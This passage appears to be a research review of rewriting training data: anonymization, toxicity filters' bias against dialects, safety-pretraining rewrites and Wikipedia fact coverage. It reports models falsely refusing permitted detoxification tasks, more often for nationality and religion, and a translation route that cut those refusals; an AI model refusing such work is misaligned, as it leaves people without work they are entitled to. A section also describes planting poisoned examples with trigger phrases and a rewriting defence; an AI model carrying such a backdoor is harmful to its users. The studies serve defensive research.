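Generative rewriting did less well in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (2026), which examined systems that look up documents before answering. Methods that used a language model to write replacement text reduced usefulness considerably more than labelling the private items did. The study measured usefulness by overlap in wording and similarity in meaning, so it penalised even harmless departures from the original. That strictness is partly justified for rare content, because a generative method may change the surrounding words, which a label leaves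 alone.

Using better models doesn't remove the conflict between protecting privacy and preserving content. *RedacBench* (2026) tested how well current language models remove sensitive information according to a stated policy. More advanced models and strategies removed more of it, but often made the remaining text significantly less useful. Jiang and colleagues expect their method to improve as rewriters do, and better rewriters plausibly will follow instructions more closely. They also suggest training future rewriters with rewards for both detecting risky content and preserving information. Without a reward for preservation, a stronger rewriter could remove more private data but also change more of the legitimate content around it.

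## Hateful and poisoned text, rewritten or deleted

The usual alternative to rewriting toxic text is to delete it, and deletion filters have often removed legitimate content, much of it by or about minorities.

### What word lists and toxicity classifiers removed

Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl and discarded every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene completions, and it included ordinary words such as "sex". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined what this filter had removed.

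They sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Clusters of mostly sexual content held only 31 percent of the pages, and others covered science, medicine, law and politics. In a sample of discarded pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list also removed text in some varieties of English far more often than in others.

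| Variety of English | Pages removed by the list | Share of the remaining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

A classifier built from tweets assigned these labels, so they are rough for longer web pages. The figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.11 percent of the pages even before filtering. The filter then removed two fifths of the pages in that dialect.

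In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of identifiable people each removed. C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. The Perspective toxicity classifier removed 0.11 to 0.13 percent for every group. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but their two quality filters affected men more and removed far more mentions. One of them, which keeps text resembling pages that Reddit users recommended, removed 44.6 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33.1 percent of those of Western women.

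Training a model to avoid toxic language can also make it worse at a dialect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2, a model from 2019. One method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent White-aligned tweets, and at the strongest setting of another method the ratio rose to almost 400.

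Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled examples that all these methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of those groups often appear in text labelled toxic. The methods are old, but developers still use toxicity classifiers to choose between rewrites. A classifier with the same bias would favour rewrites that drop the dialect or the group's name.

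### When the rewriter refuses

Rewriting can lead to deletion because many models refuse to handle hateful text, even when asked to make it harmless. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful social media posts to build ParaDeHate, a set of paired examples for training smaller detoxification models. The model failed on 4,103 posts. A more detailed prompt recovered 474 of these, and the researchers dropped the other 3,629, or 30 percent of the original posts.

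Yuan and colleagues suggest that such posts may be meaningless or impossible to make harmless, and they note that human annotators on an earlier project also gave up on some texts. That is plausible for a post that contains only abuse. But a refusal doesn't show that a post can't be rewritten, since the second prompt succeeded with some posts that the model had refused at first.

The refusals also depend on the subject. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models a one-sentence instruction to detoxify a text while preserving its meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3 to 32 percent, depending on the model and the dataset. These rates include cases where the model did the task but added moral advice. The researchers divided each topic's share of the refusals by its share of the dataset, so a ratio above 1 means models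 refused the topic disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. Refusal depended less on swear words than on how toxic the text was overall.

Translating the text into Chinese, detoxifying it there and translating it back reduced refusals from 11.78 to 1.09 percent. Im and colleagues report that the content survived, but each translation can lose more detail, as Mohamed and colleagues found when they chained translations.

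A short calculation shows how refusals affect the comparison with deletion. Suppose a detector flags a share f of the pages in some dialect, the rewriter returns usable text for a share u of the flagged pages, and each rewrite keeps a share k of the content. Deletion loses f of the dialect's content, and rewriting loses

f(1 − uk).

This example uses f = 0.42 from the C4 word list and u = 0.70 from ParaDeHate. If rewrites keep three quarters of the facts, rewriting loses 20 percent of them and deletion loses 42 percent. Dialect forms may survive much less often, because models standardize dialect even in harmless text. If only a tenth of the forms survive, rewriting loses 39 percent of them, which is hardly better than deletion. These inputs come from different kinds of text, so the results are only illustrative.

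Model rewrites also stay less close to the source than human ones. Yuan and colleagues trained one version of a small model on human rewrites of toxic posts and another on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites. They scored how similar in meaning each version's output was to the source, with 1 as the maximum. The first version scored 0.85 and the second 0.70. However, 91 percent of the second version's sentences were rated fluent, compared with 71 percent of the first's.

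### Steering the rewriter away from toxic words

The researchers behind *Detoxification for LLM* don't rely on the prompt alone. As the rewriter chooses each token, their program compares its probabilities with those of a smaller model that they had trained on hateful text. If δ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, the program calculates a strength

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

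which lies between 0 and 1. It then finds the tokens that the hateful model favours most strongly compared with the rewriter, and lowers their scores in proportion to α. A larger α also means that it penalises more tokens, up to half the vocabulary. Where the two models agree, the rewriter can write almost freely.

The program generates 18 versions of each text at six temperatures and keeps the one with the highest value of

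0.5(1 − t) + 0.5s,

where t is a toxicity score and s is the similarity in meaning between the version and the original.

To test the result, the researchers trained GPT2-XL further on 640 rewritten texts and had it continue each test prompt 25 times. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18. For hate against disabled people, a category they had left out of the rewritten data, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19. The best earlier method they tested lowered the two figures only to 0.42 and 0.25. This is strong evidence that the method reduces toxicity.

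The evidence that other content survived is weaker. GPT2-XL's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 31.8 to 30.8 percent, but guessing on the test's four-option questions would score 25 percent, so the model had little knowledge to lose. The model's continuations also became more repetitive, with the score for distinct word pairs falling from 0.43 to 0.22.

In a simpler version of the pipeline, adding the token penalties cut the chance of toxic output from 0.48 to 0.28 and left the average similarity between rewrite and original at about 0.87. Either the penalties removed almost no meaning or the similarity score is too coarse to detect the loss. The words missing from the rewritten texts included slurs and misspellings but also "waterfall", "pillow" and "nullification". The researchers acknowledge that rewriting may weaken tone and sarcasm, and that they had no systematic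 human evaluation.

Names of minorities may be at particular risk. The most characteristic words in the original hateful texts included "black", "gay" and "jews", so a model trained on those texts may favour such words, which the program would then penalise. This would repeat the problem Xu and colleagues found, but the researchers didn't test for it.

Some published rewrites have the opposite fault and keep the prejudice of the original text. In one, the speaker still feels uneasy when a Black man enters the shop, but now says so politely. The rewriter was following its instruction to preserve the meaning.

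### Turning unsafe pages into lessons

Another approach keeps the subject of an unsafe page and adds an explanation of why it is sensitive. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as material for schoolchildren, such as textbook chapters, podcasts or conversations between a parent and child. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned some of these dialogues into moral lessons.

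They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and tuned them to refuse harmful requests. They then trained the models further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken such tuning, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table also gives the average score on nine standard tests and the score on one of them, TriviaQA, whose questions are about specific facts.

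| Training text | Compliance with harmful requests | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Safest pages and rewrites | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Deleting everything unsafe made the model comply with unsafe requests more often, and adding rewrites made it comply less. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewrites also raised the average test score but lowered the score for recalling facts. Critics of rewriting fear this pattern, although differences this small could be due to chance variation between training runs.

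A published example shows how rewriting can lose facts. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about a picture of people "hanging from trees". The printed part of it leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade. The original doesn't mention trees, and the mob hanged the three men from a light pole. The rewriter appears to have replaced a specific event with the usual image of a lynching.

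The researchers first prompted for a summary without explicit details, but they found that the results often left out critical information. They got better results by asking for a teacher's script that kept every idea and in which each sentence was safe even out of context.

How a page is treated depends on its safety score, which can be badly wrong. One model the researchers tried gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure". Under their scheme, an article with that score would have been rewritten as a dialogue about refusing a harmful request. They chose more accurate classifiers for the final system, but used the higher of two scores for each page, which catches more unsafe text and also causes more false alarms.

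How much harmless text gets flagged as toxic depends heavily on the classifier. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) used models to classify harmless sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B labeled 53 percent of them toxic, compared with only 1 percent for the instruction-tuned version.

### Rewriting as a defence against planted data

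An attacker can make a model behave harmfully, often only when a certain phrase appears, by adding examples to its training data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a defense that rewrites every example before training. For each one, a program finds similar text in a collection known to be harmless and shows it to the rewriter as an example of safe text.

Rewriting with the harmless examples reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6 to 30.7 percent across five kinds of attack and four trained models. Rewriting without them reduced it only to 40.2 percent.

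To check that the models remained useful, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a separate, clean set of training examples and compared models trained on the rewrites with models trained on the originals. Across seven standard benchmarks of common knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the average change ranged from none to a gain of 2.4 percent. The benchmarks didn't test whether the rewriter had spoiled rare harmless examples.

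This gap matters because the defence changes far more harmless text than harmful text. In one of the experiments, 2 percent of the 5,000 training examples were malicious, so the program rewrote 49 harmless examples for every harmful one. A phrase planted as a trigger can look like any other rare phrase, so a rewriter that replaces odd wording with ordinary wording may remove unusual technical terms or regional expressions as well as the trigger. The harmless reference examples could add to the problem, since an unusual document has no close match among them and the rewriter may make it more typical.

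### Three ways to treat a testimony

A toxicity classifier might flag this invented statement to an inquiry into working conditions because it contains an insult: "In March 1974 the foreman called me a dirty foreigner in front of the whole shift. On Friday my name was off the rota."

The developer could delete the statement, or a rewriter could soften it to "In the 1970s a worker experienced unkind remarks about her background and later lost her job." The developer could also keep the witness's words and add a sentence before them explaining that she is quoting an ethnic insult to report abuse.

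| What the trained model can learn | Deleted | Softened | Kept with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month, and that she lost her shifts that Friday | No | No | Yes |
| That "dirty foreigner" is an insult | No | No | Yes |
| That a worker suffered abuse | No | Vaguely | Yes |
| How a witness describes abuse in her own words | No | No | Yes |
| The wording of an insult it could repeat | No | No | Yes |

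The softened version is still about discrimination at work, so it would probably score as close in meaning to the original. But it makes the abuse sound milder and hides how soon the witness lost her shifts. It could also teach a model trained on it to describe such events vaguely. Deleting the text loses more information but doesn't add a misleading account.

The selection rule in *Detoxification for LLM* would probably choose the softened version. Suppose the statement with the quotation has a toxicity of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.98, and the softened one has 0.05 and 0.85. The first scores 0.69 and the second 0.90. The instruction in *Safety Pretraining* that every sentence be safe out of context also discourages keeping the quotation, because the sentence containing the insult is safe only in context.

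Maini and colleagues also tested a method closer to the third option. They kept the original wording of unsafe passages but inserted markers that flagged them as potentially unsafe. During generation, a search procedure steered the model away from continuations likely to lead to a marker. Together with the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons, this method reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8 percent. A model can therefore be trained on the original wording of unsafe text and still become much safer, although the markers interrupt the text at random points.

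### Whether a quoted insult is legitimate content

Whether the witness's quotation is legitimate content depends on the purpose of the rewriting. Developers who want a corpus without insults have to remove it. But if they want a model that doesn't insult people, keeping the quotation may help, because it shows an insult together with the harm it did.

The case for removing hateful text is mainly that the alternatives are unreliable. A model can learn to repeat an insult from a quotation as well as from an attack, and no developer can check the context of every insult in billions of pages. A rewriter might also add the wrong explanation and present an attack as testimony. Deletion has worked well for some dangerous content. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from training data produced models that lacked the knowledge and were hard to retrain to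 misuse it. A faithful rewrite of that text would have kept the dangerous facts.

But the same researchers note that deletion doesn't seem to protect as well against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They cite Maini and colleagues' proposed explanation that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports this for toxic language. In its experiments, models recognised toxicity better when more toxic text was added to their training data. These models produced more toxic text at first, but later training could reduce their toxicity more easily. Too much toxic text weakened this benefit, so the result doesn't justify leaving every hateful page in a corpus.

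Another argument for keeping such text is fairness. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it, and that some Black speakers use a reclaimed slur among themselves without hostility. A developer who removes the word everywhere removes more text in these speakers' dialect than in standard English, so a model may learn less about how they talk.

For testimony and reclaimed slurs, the evidence favours keeping the original text with context, because deletion has not reliably made models less toxic and softening changes what the speaker said. Posts that contain only abuse are different because they have little legitimate content to preserve. A developer who rewrites text should count refusals by dialect and subject, and have people check that quoted insults still appear as quotations.

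## Wikipedia facts that rewriting leaves out

Few of the studies of private, toxic or hateful text counted the facts that a rewriter dropped. Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent did so for English Wikipedia. They had an interest in finding that ordinary rewriting loses a lot, because they had built a rival method, Atomic-Fact-Conditioned Synthesis (AFCS), which writes training text from a list of facts instead of a passage. Still, their study appears to be the most direct published measurement of fact coverage on the kind of text that developers rewrite for training.

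The paper compares AFCS with two common methods. WRAP, from Maini and colleagues, rewrites each passage in four styles. Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from NVIDIA, comes with five prompts, including ones for question-and-answer pairs and lists of knowledge. Neither method specifies which facts the rewrite must include.

### Turning an article into a list of facts

Each atomic fact in the study is a short record with a subject, a relation, a value and the source sentence that supports it. For a row in a table of prize winners, the subject would be the prize, the relation "winner in 1931" and the value a name. Some facts don't reduce to a simple property. In one record, the physician Edzard Ernst found no published evidence that a therapy called zero balancing works. A rewrite has to keep both the negation and the attribution to Ernst.

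AFCS first sends tables, lists, numbers and ordinary prose to separate prompts. The table prompt includes instructions to process every row, including the last rows of long tables, and to record facts in more than one direction, so that either the winner or the year can be the answer. The model then checks each record against its source and discards unsupported ones. Finally, it writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations or question-and-answer pairs built around the remaining facts.

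The program extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million articles. Only 35 percent came from ordinary prose, and the rest came from tables, lists and numerical details. The final corpus has 142 million samples, less than half the number of facts, which means many facts can appear only as background in a sample about something else.

Wang and colleagues checked 500 articles by hand. They found that 94.1 percent of the extracted facts were correct and that the program had found 87.6 percent of the facts in the articles. For lists and tables, it found 82.4 percent. With a single general prompt, the model found only 48.7 percent of the list and table facts, even though its only task was to write down facts.

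### When a fact counts as covered

To measure fact coverage, the researchers gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, a numbered list of facts from an article and the text that each method had generated from that article. For each fact, the model judged whether a reader could recover the exact claim from the generated text alone. It made 600,000 of these judgments, and the researchers agreed with 96 of the 100 they reviewed.

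A fact counts as kept only if the rewrite states its value explicitly and clearly attaches it to the right subject. Names, dates and numbers must match exactly, and doubtful cases count as missing. Suppose an article says that a poet won a prize at a ceremony on 14 March 1931. A rewrite fails if it mentions only "several regional poets" among the winners, names the poet but gives no year, or shortens the date to 1931.

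This strictness is appropriate for studying rare content, because a rewrite that gives only an approximate date has lost the exact one. It may be unfair to Nemotron-CC, though, because one of its prompts produces lists, and a name in a list doesn't count unless the text says what the list is about. The judge also checks only for omissions, so a rewrite could state every fact correctly, add ten false ones and still get full marks.

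### Coverage in ordinary and fact-dense articles

The table shows the percentage of facts that the judge found in the generated text.

| Articles | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.0 | 77.0 | 85.1 |
| With 1 to 19 facts | 82.2 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| With 20 to 99 facts | 82.6 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| With 100 or more facts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 82.5 |

Ordinary rewriting with WRAP left out about a quarter of the facts. A single rewrite probably leaves out more, because the judge received the text derived from each article, which should include versions in all four of WRAP's styles. If the four versions dropped facts independently, they would together keep 73 percent of the facts even if each kept only 28 percent. A paraphrase presumably keeps far more than that, so the versions must be dropping many of the same facts, as models did when they summarised one document several times.

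The loss is greatest in articles with many facts. Fewer than 5 percent of articles contain more than 92 facts, but they hold a large part of the total, since the average article has 46.7 facts and the median is 18. Some of these articles are biographies with long lists of works or awards, and others consist mostly of tables.

Rewriting may lose facts partly because the model handles too much text at once. When Wang and colleagues had their model write from separate chunks or single paragraphs, coverage in the densest articles was 68.8 and 69.6 percent, higher than with WRAP or Nemotron-CC. In articles with fewer than 20 facts, both variants did worse than WRAP and Nemotron-CC.

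### Minor people, table rows and exact dates

The researchers read 200 missing facts and found that rewrites often left out entries from lists and tables, reduced exact dates to years, and dropped people, organisations and places that an article mentions only occasionally.

The coverage figures don't suggest that rewriters are especially prone to drop these kinds of facts. WRAP covered 73.4 percent of the facts about secondary entities, 72.9 percent of those in lists and tables, and 72.5 percent of the exact dates, compared with 73.0 percent of facts overall. Nemotron-CC covered these kinds of facts at a slightly higher rate than facts in general.

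More likely, such details make up most of the missing facts because they make up most of an encyclopedia article. Reading the missing facts shows what was lost, but not which facts were most at risk. That risk seems to depend more on how many facts there are to fit into the rewrite than on what kind they are.

Models handle tables better in some tasks than in others. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes tests in which models edited files. They damaged repetitive and numerical files least and natural prose most, though the effects were small. A model editing a table can copy it row by row, but a model turning it into an essay has to choose which rows to mention.

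### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the published coverage figures look wrong. An appendix repeats the comparison for 3.1 million articles that consist only of prose. The three figures for AFCS differ from those for all articles, but the six figures for WRAP and Nemotron-CC are identical to one decimal place. Two different sets of articles are very unlikely to give the same six results, so someone probably copied the numbers from one table into the other.

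The main table has another inconsistency. Each overall score should be an average of the scores for the three groups of articles, weighted by how many facts each group contributed. WRAP's overall score of 73.0 is possible only if the densest articles supplied about 44 percent of the facts. The same calculation gives 38 to 42 percent for Nemotron-CC and 59 to 67 percent for AFCS. These shares would be equal if the judge had tested all three methods on the same facts.

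The methods may have been tested on different samples of facts, or the main table may contain the copied figures. If the AFCS column is right and the facts were the same, coverage in the densest articles would be about 67 percent for WRAP and 73 percent for Nemotron-CC, instead of 61.2 and 66.5. Dense articles would still lose the most, but the drop would be smaller than reported.

It's also unclear how the researchers chose the test facts. They have the same format as the records AFCS extracts, so they may come from the same extractor. If so, the test leaves out the roughly one in eight facts that the extractor misses, which AFCS never tries to include. If AFCS covered only half of those by chance, its true coverage would be about 81 percent instead of 85.1. The figures for WRAP and Nemotron-CC could also be too high if facts that are hard to extract are also easy to omit.

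### Similar losses in hospital notes

The Tencent study covers only English Wikipedia, so it can't show whether its result holds for other kinds of text. The closest independent measurement comes from medicine. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models rewrite 4.6 million notes from hospital records. They used Gemini 2.5 to split a sample of the notes into more than 10,000 atomic facts and check which of these were still supported by two of the models' rewrites.

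| Rewriter | Sampled notes | Notes over 2,000 words | Long notes rewritten in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 31% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 72% | 78% |

As on Wikipedia, long documents lost the most detail. Splitting the notes into pieces of about 150 words recovered much of it, especially for the weaker rewriter, but also caused more errors because the rewriter sometimes guessed at context that was in another piece. The share of rewritten statements supported by the original note fell from 90 to 87 percent for Llama and from 96 to 94 percent for Mistral.

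Liu and colleagues also trained models on the notes. Models that learned from rewritten notes predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions about as well as models that learned from the originals. But they scored 4 to 10 percent lower at assigning diagnosis codes from a list of some 8,000, a task that depends on small details. The rewrites also mentioned medical devices and specialist anatomical terms less often and general terms more often. These results match critics' prediction that rewriting makes models worse at detailed tasks but doesn't affect broad ones.

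Rewriting from a list of facts can also lose content. In an experiment reported in *ReqGenX* (2026), models split software requirements into atomic statements and then wrote new documents from them. Claude retained 53 to 84 percent of the source content, depending on the document, and GPT-4o retained as little as 23.5 percent. In some documents, most of the loss occurred during splitting, apparently because implicit or loosely structured statements were hard to separate into facts. AFCS could lose similar content from Wikipedia. It also isn't designed to preserve dialect or document layout, since it reduces each source to assertions.

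### What the trained models remember about little-known subjects

To find out how the omissions affect a trained model, Wang and colleagues further trained two existing models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, on 20 billion tokens of generated text each. They then tested the models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about simple properties of things such as people, films and places. The questions can be grouped by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

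| Model size | Monthly page views | Before | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Up to 100 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 38.2 |
| 7 billion | 100 to 1,000 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| 7 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| 7 billion | Over 10,000 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | Up to 100 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 40.3 |
| 32 billion | 100 to 1,000 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 26.6 |
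| 32 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 32 billion | Over 10,000 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 58.1 |

Training on ordinary rewrites improved recall of little-known subjects at both model sizes. For the smaller model, WRAP gained 7.4 points on the least-viewed pages and lost 1.9 points on the most-viewed ones. AFCS beat WRAP by 5.7 to 7.7 points in the two least-viewed groups but had no advantage on famous subjects.

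All the models did better on the least-viewed pages than on pages with 100 to 1,000 views, perhaps because the questions about the least-viewed pages are easier to guess. For WRAP at 7 billion parameters, the average across the four groups, weighted by number of questions, is 25.3 percent, which doesn't quite match the published overall score of 25.74 percent.

PopQA includes little-known subjects but hardly tests minor facts about them, so the worry about rewriting may still hold despite these results. A PopQA question might be about the occupation of an obscure painter. That is one of the main facts in the painter's article, so a rewriter will probably keep it, however few people read the page. Rewriting is more likely to remove details like the name of the gallery that showed the painter's work one spring. A model could do well on PopQA after training on a corpus that had lost most details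 of this kind.

### Rewrites compared with the original articles

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the original Wikipedia text, because an improvement over the model's starting point doesn't show that rewriting the articles is better than leaving them unchanged. Besides PopQA, they tested the models on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions that are hard for current models, a cleaned-up version called SimpleQA Verified, and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several articles. These are the percentages for the smaller model.

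| Test | Before | Original text | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 23.06 | 25.23 | 25.74 | 26.42 | 29.80 |
| SimpleQA | 3.63 | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 5.63 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 3.95 | 4.90 | 4.22 | 4.16 | 6.17 |
| HotpotQA | 27.78 | 28.26 | 27.08 | 27.40 | 29.82 |

On PopQA, models trained on either kind of ordinary rewrite did at least as well as those trained on the original articles, though WRAP's lead of half a point is too small to mean much. On SimpleQA Verified and HotpotQA, the original articles gave better results than either rewrite. Averaged over the four tests, the original text scored 15.6 percent, Nemotron-CC 15.5 and WRAP 15.3. With the larger model, all three averaged between 20.3 and 20.5. The models therefore learned about as much from ordinary rewrites as from the original text, even though the rewrites omitted about a quarter of the facts.

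The researchers didn't publish scores for the original text broken down by page views. Models trained on it may have learned more about obscure subjects and less about famous ones than models trained on WRAP's output, and the overall scores could still be the same as those reported. So the study doesn't show whether rewriting helps or harms the recall of rare subjects compared with leaving the articles alone.

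SimpleQA Verified is also a crude measure here. The researchers could confirm for only 555 of its 1,000 questions that the corpus had the relevant article and that the article contained the answer. The 0.7-point gap between WRAP and the original text amounts to seven questions.

### Why restating a fact helps

A model trained on original text that contains every fact may still learn few of them. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. It got only 17 percent right for the elements that appeared least often in its training data. They suggest that later training on unrelated text overwrites what the model has learned about rare subjects.

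Rewriting can make up for the facts it omits by making the remaining ones easier to learn. With 73 percent coverage, a model learns as many facts from the rewrites as from the original text if restatement makes each surviving fact about 37 percent more likely to be learned (0.73 × 1.37 ≈ 1). The average score then doesn't fall, but the model still learns nothing from the rewrites about the other 27 percent of the facts.

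The effect of restatement can be much larger than that. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote six-sentence biographies of them, with details such as birth date, birthplace and university. They trained a small model on the biographies, then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. When each person had five, with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6 percent correctly.

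Allen-Zhu and Li then looked inside the models to see why. After training on one biography per person, a model couldn't predict a person's employer from the name alone. It had learned to predict the employer only after a particular birth date, birthplace and university, so it couldn't answer a direct question about the employer. With varied biographies, the model linked each fact to the person's name. New wording alone raised accuracy to 41 percent, while five different orderings of the same sentences raised it to 70 percent.

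Their model also became better at answering questions about people with a single biography when other people in the data had several. Restating facts about famous people may therefore help a model recall facts about obscure ones. However, every biography in these experiments kept all six facts, so the results show how much restatement helps when no facts are lost, but not whether rewriters preserve facts.

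Experiments with real text have produced similar results. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,449 SimpleQA questions with sources on Wikipedia. They trained it on the relevant articles in several forms, generating about 4 billion words for each synthetic method.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
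| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Varied study texts | 66.3% |

For the study texts, the model first proposed ways to learn each article, such as putting its events on a timeline or linking it to related topics, and then wrote texts that used them. The score matched what the original model scored when it could read the relevant articles while answering. But the articles were only about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When the researchers added study texts for 4 or 16 times as many articles, the score dropped substantially, and they had to change the training settings and add much more general text to recover it.

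Lin and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic texts contained the answers to 100 of the questions. With about 75 texts per article, every method covered most of the answers. Evidently, many facts that a few rewrites omit will appear if a model writes dozens of texts about the article. The question-and-answer method covered the most answers but taught the model less than the study texts did, so coverage can't explain why some methods taught more than others in this experiment. But few developers could afford to generate 75 versions of every page in a web corpus.

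*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives results for more modest rewriting. A partly trained model scored 23.76 percent on SimpleQA after training ten times on original Wikipedia text, 27.39 percent after training ten times on a single rewrite, and 28.94 percent after training once on each of ten rewrites. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite. The model had probably already seen the original articles, so even one rewrite would have given it a second wording. To limit losses in long documents, the developers rewrote them in pieces while showing the rewriter the surrounding text, and checked each result against its source. They rewrote each collection at most twice for the final corpus.

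Paraphrasing alone soon stops helping. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes a method for generating texts about the connections between people and things in a small set of documents. As the amount of generated text grew, accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, but it rose much less with plain paraphrases. When Wang and colleagues adapted the method to Wikipedia, however, it raised the PopQA score by less than half a point.

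Developers can also train on the original text and rewrites together. Liu and colleagues did this for 391 diagnosis codes that appeared only ten times each in their data. They trained one model on the original notes and another on the originals plus rewrites. Adding the rewrites raised the score on these codes from 0.036 to 0.104, where 1 is perfect. Both scores are low, but the result is direct evidence that rewrites can help with rare content when the originals stay in the training data.

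### What happens when half the facts are missing

Restatement helps a lot, but coverage also matters. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of AFCS that consisted only of questions and answers. With all the facts and several questions about each, the smaller model scored 27.03 on PopQA. When they removed half of the facts and wrote more questions about the rest, keeping the amount of training text the same, the score fell to 24.84, below the 25.23 for the original articles.

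Removing half the facts cut the model's gain over its starting score of 23.06 by slightly more than half, from 3.97 points to 1.78. Extra questions about the remaining facts did not make up for any of the loss on this test. About two thirds of the gain remained on SimpleQA and three quarters on SimpleQA Verified, but none remained on HotpotQA.

Restating the facts also affected the PopQA score. It was 25.72 when the researchers kept all the facts but wrote only one question about each, and 29.80 when they used all four kinds of text instead of questions alone.

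Coverage alone doesn't determine how well a model learns. The method's chunk and paragraph versions covered fewer facts than WRAP in articles with fewer than 100 facts, yet they scored higher on PopQA, at 27.43 and 26.35. Something about the form of the text must have compensated for the missing facts, at least those PopQA doesn't cover.

The experiment that removed half the facts probably understates how much the same amount of omission would harm minor facts in a real corpus. It compares scores on questions about main facts, and the removed half presumably included its share of those. Rewriting that drops the gallery but keeps the painter's occupation lowers PopQA scores only slightly.

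The models' earlier training data also almost certainly included Wikipedia, because all of them had been trained at length on general web text before these experiments. They could therefore still retain facts from the original articles that WRAP omitted. In effect, the researchers tested a form of mixing in which the original text came first and the rewrites later. Nobody has yet measured how well a model learns minor facts when it is trained on the rewritten articles but never on the originals.

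Some of what a model has learned doesn't show up when it gives a single answer. Before the extra training, the smaller model answered 4 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly in a single attempt, and 29.6 percent correctly at least once in 64 attempts. The 64-attempt figure was 34.5 percent after training on WRAP and 37.5 percent after training on AFCS. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses, but rewriting seems to have added knowledge that the model can't reliably retrieve.

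A model can improve greatly on general tests while barely improving at recall of this kind. In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on 100 billion tokens of general text and measured its average on 12 tests of reading, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The average rose from 57.8 to 68.2, while the PopQA score rose only from 23.06 to 23.18. When they replaced 5 billion of those tokens with AFCS text, the general average rose by one more point and the PopQA score by almost three.

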